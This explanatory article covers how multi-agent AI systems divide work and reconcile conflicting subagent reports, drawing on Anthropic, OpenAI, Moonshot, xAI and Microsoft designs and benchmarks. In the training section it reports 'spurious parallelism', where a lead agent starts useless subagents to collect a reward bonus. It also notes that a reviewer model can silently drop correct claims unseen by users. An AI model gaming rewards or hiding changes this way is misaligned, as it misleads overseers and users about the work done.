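# How AI orchestrators and subagents divide work, check each other and settle disagreements

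## What orchestrators and subagents are, and where their disagreements come from

A multi-agent AI system puts several language models to work on one task. Usually one of them, the orchestrator or lead agent, splits the task, hands the parts to the others, called subagents, and combines their results. Research assistants, chat products and programming tools all work this way. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about such tools, noted in March that coding agents now widely support the pattern.

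In most of these products, the subagents never argue with each other. Each one works alone, sees little or nothing of the others' work, and reports to the lead agent, which decides what goes into the answer. If two reports conflict, the lead may be the only one to notice. In systems that do let agents argue, the result depends on which agent has which evidence and on the rule for reaching a decision. Neither arrangement is sure to do better than a single agent.

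### One request from start to finish

OpenAI gives developers the example of pasting in two short release notes and asking for one combined summary. Release A lets users filter a search by date, and old queries keep working. Release B changes an export function to return a download link instead of the file itself, so customers have to update their software.

The request goes to the main agent. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly using tools and reading the results. *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the agent assembles the relevant text, proposes a next step, runs a tool, records the result, and repeats until it is time to stop. The model's context is everything it can see when it acts. The context window limits the length of that text, which developers measure and pay for in tokens, units roughly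 the size of a short word.

Here the main agent is the orchestrator. It creates one subagent for each release and writes each a brief asking it to extract the changes customers will notice and any steps they must take, using only the notes for that release. Each subagent has its own context. The first should find the date filter and no required steps, and the second should find the changed export and the update that goes with it. Each sends back a report, usually a summary of its work. The orchestrator waits for both, then synthesizes the two reports into one labelled summary. It is instructed not to invent missing details.

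These two subagents have almost nothing to disagree about, since they read about different releases. The lead can also check their work easily, because the developer put both notes into the lead's context. On larger jobs, checking is often harder. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes a research subagent that explores dozens of files and returns only its final message. The lead works from that message and may summarise it again for the user.

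The brief carries equally little information from the lead to the subagent. A subagent in Anthropic's system gets a description of its role, its tools and usually the project's standing instructions, but none of the lead's conversation. If the lead leaves an error message or an earlier decision out of the brief, the subagent starts without it. The exception is a "fork", which starts with a copy of the whole conversation.

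### A standard interface

OpenAI also documents six actions, in beta, that its agents use to interact with each other. The lead agent is always named "root".

| Action | Effect |
| :- | :- |
| `spawn_agent` | Creates a subagent and gives it a first task |
| `send_message` | Leaves a message for an existing agent without starting a new turn |
| `followup_task` | Gives an existing subagent more work and sets it going |
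| `wait_agent` | Waits for an update from another agent |
| `interrupt_agent` | Stops another agent's current turn but keeps its context |
| `list_agents` | Shows all the agents, their status and their latest task messages |

None of the six compares answers, counts votes or flags a conflict. Root combines the agents' answers, and how it handles conflicts depends on what the developer asks for. In OpenAI's code-review example, root starts three agents on the same proposed change to check correctness, security and missing tests, respectively. The only instruction for handling disagreements is to "reconcile duplicate or conflicting findings".

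The subagents could argue with each other, since any of them can send messages. But each agent's final answer goes straight to the parent that created it, and the standard set-up doesn't require a discussion first. An outsider may see little of their messages. This interface encrypts them, and in the related interface behind the release-notes example, the live record can omit their content, though developers can inspect each subagent's saved history afterwards.

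Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, waits for all the requested results, then returns one consolidated response. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, subagents report back to the conversation that started them. Subagents that the lead has named can also message each other, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, but sustained discussion is meant for "agent teams", an experimental feature that is off by default. One suggested use is debugging an app that quits after a single message. Five teammates each take a different theory of the cause and try to disprove the others' theories.

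*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls the arrangement with one coordinating agent "centralised". It distinguishes this from hierarchies with several levels of coordinator, decentralised groups that negotiate directly, and systems in which all the agents read from and write to a common message pool. The centralised arrangement's weak point is that everything has to pass through the lead. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a security subagent that finds a flaw in how a program checks logins. The flaw also matters to the subagent judging the program's architecture, but that subagent learns of it only if the lead recognises the connection and passes it on.

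### Why split the work at all

According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026), multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and some teams spent months on elaborate designs before finding that better instructions to one agent worked equally well. Anthropic still finds three situations in which splitting the work among agents is worthwhile.

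Some work can run in parallel, such as research into several markets at once. Parallel agents finish sooner than if the same work were done in sequence. But they often take longer than a single agent would, because they do much more work in total. Anthropic considers thoroughness the main benefit, ahead of speed.

Another reason to use subagents is to keep the context clean, because models tend to answer less well as irrelevant text piles up. For example, when a customer-support agent diagnosing a fault looks up the order, it adds more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history to its context. A subagent can read that history instead and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that the diagnosis needs.

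The last is specialisation. An agent with twenty or more tools often struggles to pick the right one, and some instructions conflict, such as a support agent's instruction to be patient and a code reviewer's instruction to be critical, so developers can give each subagent its own tools and instructions. Anthropic also lets them run each subagent on a different model, whereas in the OpenAI interface described above, all subagents use the model named in the request.

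Splitting work is useful because the agents work separately, but that separation also lets conflicts arise unnoticed. Agents that read different material at the same time, perhaps with different tools, have no chance to find out that they have diverged.

### Four sources of disagreement

It matters which source is at work, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Agents may disagree because they have different evidence. If one subagent reads a company's annual report for 2024 and another reads the one for 2025, they may return different headcounts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a study of questions on which sources diverge, used a language model to sort 402 conflicts between sources into four groups: differences of timing, of scope or definition, of measurement, and direct disagreement between reports. In the first three groups, each source can be right for the date, definition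 or method it uses, so an orchestrator that rejects one of them may be adding an error.

Agents may also read the brief differently. Asked for a country's largest cities, one agent ranks them by population within the city limits and another by metropolitan area, perhaps from the same table. *DiscoUQ* (2026) describes a method that helps distinguish this from a difference in evidence. Five agents with different reasoning styles answer a question. When they split, a language model scores how far the majority and the minority cite the same facts, and judges whether their reasoning diverged at the initial framing, in the middle or only at the conclusion. Agents that cite the same facts but diverge at the framing have probably understood the question differently.

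Agents can also disagree by chance. A language model usually produces text by sampling from probabilities, so when two copies of one agent get the same question about a film, one may search for the director and the other for the cast. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. Ten runs on the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model.

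Models were less accurate on questions where their paths varied more. They answered 82% to 87% of questions correctly when they took at most two different paths, and 41% to 65% when they took four or more. Hard questions explain part of that gap, but the link held for three of the four models after Mehta controlled for difficulty. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

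Not all of this variation does harm. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents given the same task repeatedly were fairly consistent in choosing the same tools in the same order (a mean score of 0.87) but less consistent in the details they passed to those tools (0.69). Consistency in the choice and order of tools was associated with success, while variation in the details was not significantly related to it.

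Finally, the agents may run on different underlying models, which can weigh the same material in opposite ways. When a user's remembered preference contradicts a developer's written procedure, one model may follow the user and another the developer. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) covers 1,383 such runs. The share decided in favour of the written procedure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the model and the type of conflict. The models differed most over permissions, meaning what the agent may do, which is also where a wrong choice has the worst consequences. In those conflicts, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, sided with the procedure in 97% of the decided runs, while another model leaned the opposite way.

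Agents can also disagree because their goals conflict. If one agent has instructions to cut costs and another to shorten delivery times, the two can agree on every fact and still recommend different suppliers. More evidence will not settle that disagreement, so someone has to rank the goals.

### Ways to settle a disagreement

Designers have six main ways to settle a disagreement over facts or interpretation, and they often combine them.

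The simplest way to settle a disagreement is for the orchestrator to read the conflicting reports and write the answer it judges best. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 systems and found that decision by a single agent was the most common method. They call it "dictatorial", though the deciding agent may consult the others first. Their category also includes arbiters, which are worth treating separately here. An arbiter rules on conflicting outputs but takes no part in the work, so it did not write the briefs and has no report of its own to defend. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists an agent whose sole responsibility is arbitration among the remedies for agents with overlapping duties.

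A majority vote adopts the answer that more than half of the agents give, so it produces no result when no answer has that much support. (A plurality vote adopts the answer with the most support, even if that is less than half.) In one test for *DiscernBench* (2026), three specialist agents each recommended an action, and the researchers had to leave the case unresolved when all three recommendations differed.

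In multi-agent debate, the agents answer, read each other's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. The aim is consensus, which Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, defines as no agent disagreeing with the proposed solution. The agents may never reach it, so almost all the systems in Tillmann's review stop after a fixed number of rounds, and if the agents still disagree then, another rule has to choose the answer. Most systems in the review decide by majority vote, a judge or consensus, and *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) compares the same three classes.

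To check an answer against its source rather than rely on the agents' opinions, someone can reopen the document, rerun the calculation or test the program. In one of OpenAI's examples, two subagents look up one proposal each, and the lead has instructions to fetch one of the two proposals itself and use the result to check the final comparison. The lead can also delegate the check. Anthropic describes a verification subagent that receives the finished work, the criteria for success and the tools to test it, but doesn't need the history of how the work was done.

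The remaining option is to ask a human. Anthropic suggests either this or returning the best attempt with caveats as a fallback when an agent and its checker keep going back and forth without making progress. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) goes further and uses the pattern of disagreement to decide what the system should do next, including whether to escalate, so agreement is not always the aim. Which agents can ask the user depends on the product. In Claude Code, Anthropic withholds the tool for asking the user questions from ordinary subagents, so one that doubts its brief has to raise this with the lead or guess.

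## How Anthropic's Research feature reconciles separate reports

Research, a feature of Anthropic's Claude, answers questions by searching the web, the user's Google Workspace files and other connected sources. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes the feature's agents. The lead agent settles any disagreement between its subagents' reports itself, with no vote, debate or arbiter.

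### From the question to the cited answer

The lead first plans its approach and saves the plan to a memory outside its context, because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost partway through the job. The lead then writes the briefs and starts three to five subagents at once. Each subagent searches on its own, often running three or more tool calls at the same time. After each round of results, it judges their quality, looks for gaps and adjusts its next query. When it has enough, it condenses its findings and sends them to the lead.

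The lead agent waits for all the subagents to finish, combines their findings and decides whether they answer the question. If they don't, it can change its plan or start more subagents. Once it has enough information, it passes everything to a citation agent, which searches the documents and the draft for the passage behind each claim. The user then receives the report with citations.

Running agents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. But while a set of subagents is working, the lead agent can't redirect them, they can't coordinate with each other, and one slow search holds up the rest. If two of them find contradictory figures, the lead can't notice until both have finished and condensed their notes.

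This is how the feature worked in June 2025, when Anthropic was testing it with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents. Anthropic's more recent developer guides still describe the same basic arrangement, but the company has released several newer models since, and details such as the number of subagents may have changed. In June 2025, Anthropic also expected to let agents start new subagents before a whole set had finished, though it warned that this would make results harder to coordinate.

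### Writing the briefs

A lead agent's brief to a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear boundaries. Anthropic arrived at this list after its early lead agents wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Reports like these can appear to conflict when they describe different years.

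The guidance on tools matters because a subagent that searches the web for something recorded only in a company's Slack messages will never find it. Human testers also noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms, websites written to rank well in search engines, over academic PDFs and personal blogs that ranked lower, so Anthropic added advice on source quality to the prompts. If a subagent picks a poor source, that choice shapes any later disagreement before the lead reads the subagent's report.

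Early leads also judged effort badly, and some started 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic responded by writing rules into the prompt:

| Type of question | Agents | Tool calls |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 subagents | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | Possibly more than 10 subagents | No set number, but clearly divided responsibilities |

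Other early agents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, or carried on when they already had what they needed. Some distracted each other with constant updates. Anthropic fixed most of these problems by rewriting prompts, but a small change to the lead agent can alter the subagents' behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

### What a summary leaves out

Part of a subagent's job is to condense information, and some of it is lost in the process. Anthropic compares this loss to a "game of telephone", in which a message changes slightly each time a player passes it on.

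In an invented example, a user asks for a profile of a haulage company, including its revenue per employee. One subagent covers the company's finances and another its working conditions. The first finds an annual report that lists 4,200 employees at the end of 2025. The second finds a sustainability report that lists 5,600 for the same date, with a footnote that this includes 1,400 contractors. The lead didn't ask either subagent for definitions, so the summaries it receives read "headcount at end of 2025: 4,200 (annual report)" and "headcount at end of 2025: 5,600 (sustainability report)".

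The lead can tell that the figures differ by 1,400 and that both come from the company for the same date. It can't tell whether a subagent misread a table, whether one document covers a subsidiary that the other omits, or whether the two count different people. A good guess would be that only one count includes contractors, but nothing in the summaries favours that over the other explanations. If revenue is €840 million, the answer is €200,000 in revenue per head on one count and €150,000 on the other.

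Averaging the two headcounts gives 4,900, which is wrong on either definition. If the lead agent prefers the annual report because it seems more official, it gets the right number of employees by luck and discards a figure that is also correct. The citation agent may well miss the problem, because its job is to find support for each claim and both numbers appear in their sources. Anthropic's grading doesn't check for this directly either. A language model scores each finished report on whether its claims match the sources, whether the citations are right, whether it covers everything the user asked for, how good the sources are, and how efficiently the agents used their tools. A report that silently dropped one of the headcounts could score well on all of these.

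The easiest remedy is to check the sources. The lead, or a new subagent, opens both documents at the passages with the figures and finds the footnote. This is easier if the original material is still available. Anthropic suggests that subagents save some kinds of output as files and give the lead a short reference to them, which preserves the detail without filling the lead's context.

A second search makes more sense when neither document defines its terms. A new subagent could look for a filing that lists employees and contractors separately, but the lead has to ask for the definition in the brief. If the lead writes only "confirm the headcount", the subagent may come back with a news article that repeats the 5,600 figure. The lead then has two reports with that figure and one with a different figure, and still doesn't know why the figures differ.

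If the lead can't explain the gap, it can say so and give both figures with their sources. The user then knows that the revenue per employee is uncertain. If a check does explain the gap, the lead can report 4,200 employees, or 5,600 including contractors.

A better brief would have avoided most of this trouble with an output format that required the date, definition and original wording for every figure. This would have added a few dozen tokens to each report.

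The problem is worse when only one subagent looks up the headcount, because the lead receives a single figure and has no reason to check it. Leads notice disagreements where briefs overlap, and Anthropic advises writing briefs that don't overlap. Removing duplicate searches saves money, but it also removes some accidental cross-checks.

### Coordination or more tokens?

On an internal research test, a system with Opus 4 as the lead and Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. In Anthropic's example, the task was to name all the board members of the companies in the information technology part of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed, while the lead divided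 the work among subagents and succeeded. These results are easy to combine because the lead mostly has to join lists, so the example is little evidence of how well a lead handles reports that contradict each other.

The two systems also may not have used the same number of tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat. A multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat, which is nearly four times as many as a single agent.

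Anthropic also analysed performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concludes that several agents do better mainly because together they use enough tokens on the task.

The 80% figure is a correlation, so it doesn't show that extra tokens always help. Doubling Claude Sonnet 3.7's token budget improved performance less than switching to Sonnet 4 did. A single agent also can't keep using more tokens indefinitely, because its context fills up, so extra agents help partly by providing more context space.

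Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, allows a closer comparison because it can work alone or lead a swarm of subagents. In the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a single agent scored 60.6% on BrowseComp working normally, and 74.9% when it discarded its accumulated history when its context got too full and then carried on. The swarm scored 78.4%. A single agent could therefore get 14.3 of the swarm's 17.8 extra points, and some of the remaining 3.5 may also come from extra tokens.

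The swarm also outscored the single agent on two other tests, but these results are less informative. On WideSearch, which asks for many facts collected into a table, the score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%, but Moonshot ran the single agent without such context management and counted any task that overflowed the context as a failure. On Moonshot's in-house test, the score rose from 41.6% to 58.3%, but Moonshot had designed the tasks to reward splitting the work.

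One experiment, in *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), did match costs when comparing a swarm led by Claude Haiku 4.5 with the same model working alone. The single agent could keep reasoning and revising until it had spent as much money as the swarm did on average. On writing long survey articles, the extra budget raised the single agent's score from 26.2 to 31.3 out of 100, but the swarm scored 40.5. The swarm also won on web search and on questions about long sets of documents, but not on finding the causes of software failures.

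This is good evidence that spending isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of coordination, because the swarm's lead could hand work to six different models from six companies while the single agent worked alone. In another of their tests, GPT-5-mini alone scored 6.3 on web search, a vote among the six models scored 26.7, and a swarm led by the much stronger GPT-5.4 scored 38.7. Much of the improvement can therefore come from having several models try, without a lead to coordinate them.

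On search tasks, most of the benefit of using multiple agents seems to come from reading more text than fits in one context window, and less from dividing the work well. Anthropic doubts that the benefit extends to most coding tasks, which it says have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel.

### How well newer models lead

SwarmBench mainly tests lead agents. It has 400 problems across eight tasks, including competition maths, downloading the correct versions of files, and a treasure hunt in which the lead directs scouts and carriers around a hidden map. The lead can't use the task's tools or answer the question itself, so it has to delegate. Every lead picks its subagents from the same six small models.

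Gao and colleagues tested ten leads, all from before the current generation. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5 out of 100, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. A small Qwen model had the lowest, 25.2. No lead scored above about 10 on the treasure hunt or on finding the causes of software failures.

A language model also gave each lead separate scores for splitting the task, delegating the parts and combining the results. Leads consistently scored lowest on combining results, and weaker models did especially badly at it.

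When the lead combined results, the grader looked for faults such as waiting for a subagent and then ignoring its report, trusting one subagent uncritically when the evidence conflicts, and finishing before taking the reports into account. A lead could mishandle the two headcounts above in similar ways. Gao and colleagues don't say how often each fault occurred, so we can't tell from the low scores which was most common. The grades are reasonably reliable. For combining results, they correlated at 0.73 with those of a human who scored 50 runs per task.

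Lead agents scored higher when Gao and colleagues gave them written lessons from earlier runs, such as workflows that had succeeded and notes on what each subagent model does well. GPT-5.4's score rose from 48.2 to 54.7 on long articles and from 10.0 to 16.4 on software failures. The notes on the subagent models helped most, so leads seem to do poorly partly because they lack information about their subagents. But lessons from a different task can lower scores. Haiku 4.5's web search score fell from 19.1 to 11.4 when it received lessons from document questions.

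Older models had similar trouble. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, examined failures in four kinds of multi-agent system. They attributed only 32.4% of the failures to the agents doing the work, and most of the rest to the lead. They then tested models from 2025 as leads over seven subagents on 679 tasks. Every model scored between 58% and 70% on how accurately it understood and used its subagents' output without inventing anything, though some of the models were far apart on other measures.

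They also found that more reasoning could make a lead agent perform worse. Switching GPT-5 from high to low reasoning effort cut its token use by about 69% and raised the share of steps it got right from 25% to 30%. They think this happened because a lead's context already holds long logs from several agents, and its own reasoning crowds them out.

Anthropic, by contrast, found that letting Claude think at length before acting improved its reasoning and efficiency. The two results may be compatible. Anthropic's subagents condense their findings before the lead reads them, which leaves the lead more room to think, whereas the leads in Zhu and colleagues' tests had to work through verbose logs. If that explains the difference, shorter reports make it easier for the lead to think but harder for it to see why two reports disagree.

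### Training a model to delegate

Anthropic improved its 2025 system mostly by rewriting prompts. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5 to lead subagents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the choices that earned a higher reward.

Only the lead is trained, while the subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm*, a help page for the next version, compares this to training the coach while leaving the players as they are. Moonshot kept the subagents fixed for two reasons. Some subagents can do badly when the final answer is right, or well when it is wrong, so it is hard to know which agents to reward. Training the lead and subagents together is also unstable. With the subagents fixed, the lead can learn to use their reports as outside information, like search results.

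The reward for each attempt has three parts:

reward = result + λ₁ × parallel + λ₂ × finished

"Result" measures how well the system did the task. "Parallel" is a bonus for creating subagents, and "finished" is a bonus for subtasks the subagents complete. The two λs set the size of the bonuses.

Without the first bonus, training can end in what Moonshot calls serial collapse, where the lead stops delegating and does everything itself. This could happen because an untrained lead writes poor briefs and gets poor reports, so it gets more reward by working alone. Training then reinforces working alone, and the lead gets less and less practice at delegating, even on tasks where delegating would eventually work better.

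The lead can collect the bonus for creating subagents by starting many that have nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The bonus for finished subtasks is meant to prevent this. Moonshot gradually reduces both bonuses to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result.

Moonshot also limits how long an attempt may take, using a measure called critical steps. Each stage counts as the lead's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose the lead takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the agents took 53 in total. Splitting the longest job into two halves of 15 steps reduces the count to 16. Adding another subagent with a 5-step job leaves the count the same. The measure therefore favors an even division of work, but it does not account for the extra tokens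 that additional subagents use.

The training tasks involve searching many sources at once, following several lines of reasoning or reading very long documents. They are hard to finish one step at a time within the limits, and Moonshot never tells the model to split them. Accuracy and the number of parallel subagents rose together during training. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. K2.5 could direct up to 100 subagents, and the current version, trained with the same method, can direct up to 300, according to Kimi's *Agent Swarm*.

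This training doesn't automatically carry over to other settings, and a lead that has learned to rely on one set of subagents may do much worse with another. On SwarmBench, K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other lead but came ninth out of ten overall. It scored 12.1 on SwarmBench's web search questions, compared with 79.0 in Moonshot's own tests on the benchmark those questions come from. SwarmBench uses only 50 of that benchmark's questions and gives the lead small subagents from other companies, while Moonshot's swarm uses copies of Kimi.

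Moonshot's reward does not directly address disagreement. A lead that checks two conflicting headcounts gets the same reward for the result as one that guesses correctly between them. Checking raises the average reward if it leads to more correct answers, but the lead can learn this only from the final score.

Other designs give the lead even less to learn from. *MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) trains a lead to write out the whole arrangement of subagents at once, including how to combine their outputs. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The lead gets no intermediate results, so it can't respond to a conflict it didn't plan for. Users can limit the lead to at most one subagent. This is useful because using several agents often helped little in early tests, even on hard competition maths. So a lead that rarely delegates has sometimes learned the right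 strategy rather than collapsed.

Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed whether they train their coding agents to coordinate in this way, according to Zhang's (2026) survey of 84 papers, systems and benchmarks, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*. Zhang divides a lead's job into five decisions: when to start a subagent, which agent to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. A lead with two unexplained headcounts faces that decision when it chooses between searching again and writing the answer with what it has.

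## How Grok and Microsoft Copilot handle disagreement between models

In Anthropic's Research, the lead agent settles conflicts alone. Grok's multi-agent mode instead lets the agents discuss a question before their leader answers it. In Microsoft Copilot's Critique feature, a model from one company reviews a draft by a model from another. Copilot's Council feature has two models write separate reports and gives the user both.

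| Feature | Who can see a disagreement | Who settles it | What the user gets |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Grok's multi-agent mode | The agents and their leader | The leader | One answer |
| Critique | The reviewing model | The reviewing model | One revised report |
| Council | A judge model and the user | The user | Two reports and a summary |

### Grok's discussion and its single answer

Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now calls itself SpaceXSI in much of its documentation. According to xAI's *Multi Agent* guide for developers, each request starts either 4 or 16 agents, which research and discuss the query. A designated leader then synthesizes their discussion into an answer.

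Suppose two of Grok's agents found the conflicting headcounts for the haulage company in the previous section, 4,200 and 5,600. Unlike Anthropic's subagents, they could discuss the difference, and one might point out that its figure includes contractors. But xAI doesn't document what the agents are required to discuss, whether they ever vote, or what the leader does if they still disagree at the end.

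Developers can't find out from the output either, because they can read only the leader's tool calls and final answer. xAI encrypts the subagents' reasoning and results, and includes them only if the developer asks, so that a later turn can build on them. xAI says it does this to keep the response "clean and focused". Developers pay for the subagents' tokens but can't read a correct objection that the leader ignored.

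The consumer app may show more. AI Tool Briefing's *Grok 4.20 Review* (2026) describes a display of each agent's contribution and the points where the final answer departed from it, which would at least let users notice when the leader overruled an agent.

The developer version was still in beta in late November 2026, and it runs only on Grok 4.20. According to SpaceXSI's *Release Notes*, that model launched for developers in March and three more Grok models have followed, most recently Grok 4.7 in September.

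### Named agents and the 65% claim

Commentators describe Grok's agents in much more detail than xAI does. They usually describe a leader called Grok with three specialist teammates: Harper for research, Benjamin for logic and Lucas for contrary views. Skila AI attributes to xAI a four-phase process of "think, debate, consensus, synthesize". Build Fast with AI (2026) instead lists the four phases as splitting the task, analysing it in parallel, debating and combining the output.

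xAI's guide contains neither the names nor the phases. It does mention that agents specialise in activities such as searching and analysing data. Tech Jacks Solutions, which uses the names itself, warns that they come from independent write-ups.

The names may still be real. A third-party page called *Grok 4.2* reproduces unconfirmed text that it presents as Grok's instructions. In that text, Grok leads Harper, Benjamin and Lucas, and has tools for sending messages to teammates and waiting for replies. But according to the text, all the agents get the same prompt and tools, which fits poorly with the idea of three built-in specialists.

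Many of these articles also repeat that the agents' cross-checking cuts hallucinations (false statements a model makes up) by 65%. Verdent attributes this figure to xAI and describes it as a fall from about 12% with a single model to 4.2%. Intelligibberish's *xAI's Grok 4.20 Uses Four AI Agents That Argue With Each Other* (2026) also gives 65%, but as a reduction from Grok 4.1, the previous model. If that is the right comparison, some or all of the improvement could come from the newer model rather than the extra agents.

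Neither xAI's guide nor its release notes contain the figure, and Intelligibberish noted in February that xAI had published no technical post or paper on the design. The figure may have started in a post on X. Without a primary source, we can't tell which questions xAI used, what it counted as a hallucination or whether both systems could search the web, so the figure shouldn't count as evidence that discussion between agents works.

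AI Tool Briefing's reviewer asked 50 factual questions, of which Grok answered 47 correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 45 and ChatGPT 44. A difference of two or three questions could easily be chance, and the reviewer didn't test one Grok agent working alone, so the test doesn't show whether using several agents made Grok more accurate. The reviewer blames all three of Grok's errors on outdated X posts that Harper had used as sources. If so, the other agents failed to catch the kind of mistake that cross-checking is supposed to prevent.

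The Decoder reports that Grok 4.20 set a record of 78% on part of a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. This part measures how often a model responds that it doesn't know an answer instead of inventing one, so the score isn't comparable with the 4.2%. xAI sells Grok 4.20 with reasoning, without reasoning and in multi-agent mode, so one score for the model doesn't show what the extra agents add.

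### Critique gives the reviewer the last word

Researcher is the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that writes long reports from the web and a user's work files. In March 2026, Microsoft added a feature to it called Critique, in which a GPT model from OpenAI plans the research, searches and writes a draft. Claude then reviews the draft before the user sees it.

*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a blog post by a Microsoft employee (gauravanand, 2026), says the reviewer checks for reliable sources, complete coverage of the request, and a precise citation for every key claim. The reviewer also "generates an enhanced report", so Claude both finds the faults and writes the corrections, although the post says the review strengthens the report "without turning the reviewer into a second author". Microsoft does not describe a step in which GPT can reply.

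This makes it hard to tell checking from rewriting. If GPT's draft gave the headcount as 5,600 including contractors and Claude changed it to 4,200, the user would see 4,200 in the report. Microsoft doesn't mention showing users the draft or a list of changes. Comments from the reviewer would leave a record of the disagreement, but a reviewer that returns a new version can remove a correct claim without the user noticing.

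Like Anthropic's citation agent, Claude may also find nothing wrong with a draft that gives only one of the headcounts and cites it accurately.

Critique is still in early access for organisations in Microsoft's Frontier programme, and administrators must first allow Anthropic's models. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes Critique as the automatic default, but Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026), a notice to administrators, says it runs when the user selects it. In August, Microsoft's *Critique in Researcher* (2026) listed general release as planned for December 2026. Microsoft expects to let the two models swap roles eventually, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude*.

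### How much the second model helps

Microsoft reports that Researcher with Critique scored 13.88% higher than the best earlier system on DRACO, a test of research reports. *DRACO* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, describes 100 tasks in ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. Perplexity, which sells a competing research agent, built the tasks from its own users' requests.

Each task has an average of about 39 criteria, written by experts with help from a language model. About half concern factual accuracy, and the rest cover the depth of analysis, presentation and citations. A judge model decides whether a report meets each one, and the score for the task is:

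score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of the positive weights

Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights, as low as −500 for dangerous medical advice. Scores below zero count as zero.

Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge. With the same judge, the best system in the paper, Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 50.4%. Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher, or about 57.4%, a relative improvement of 13.88%.

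But that compares two companies' products, which differ in much more than whether they have a reviewer. Microsoft also compared Critique with Researcher running on a single model, and the gains there were smaller:

| Part of the score | Gain over single-model Researcher |
| :- | :- |
| Breadth and depth of analysis | 3.33 points |
| Presentation | 3.04 points |
| Factual accuracy | 2.58 points |

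Citations also improved, but less than breadth and depth did. No part of the score rose by more than 3.33 points, so the reviewer probably accounts for less than half of Researcher's 7-point lead over Perplexity's system.

Even the smaller gain might not require a second company's model. GPT might have improved the report by reviewing its own draft, but Microsoft doesn't report testing that. It also doesn't report how many extra tokens Critique uses, so a single model given as many tokens might have done as well.

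The gains were statistically significant in eight of the ten fields, but not for academic questions or "needle in a haystack" tasks, which involve finding obscure information. According to gauravanand, citations improved mainly because the reviewer made better use of existing sources, without widening the search. If so, Critique is less likely to help when GPT has missed the document that would settle the question.

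The choice of judge affects the scores far more than Critique does. The Perplexity system scored 50.4% with GPT-5.2 as the judge, 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top four systems kept the same order under all three judges, so comparisons under one judge are still informative. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists a later score of 77.7% for an Anthropic model, but that score comes from a different judge, so it doesn't show that the model beats Critique.

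Perplexity's choice of tasks may also exaggerate Microsoft's lead. It started with requests where its users had given the answer a thumbs-down or reacted badly to it. It then sent a task back for revision if its own system scored above 90%. Both steps favour tasks that are hard for Perplexity's system but may not be hard for a competitor's.

DRACO grades only the finished report, so it can't show how often Claude corrected GPT or replaced a correct claim with a wrong one. The results also predate the addition of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol to Copilot in September 2026 (rquickenden, 2026, *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot*), and a reviewer may improve a stronger model's draft by more or less.

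### Council leaves the decision to the user

Council, which users select as "Model Council" in Researcher, runs a GPT model and a Claude model on the same question at the same time. Each writes a complete report without discussing it with the other. A third model, the judge, then reads both reports and writes a cover letter describing where they agree, where they differ and what each adds.

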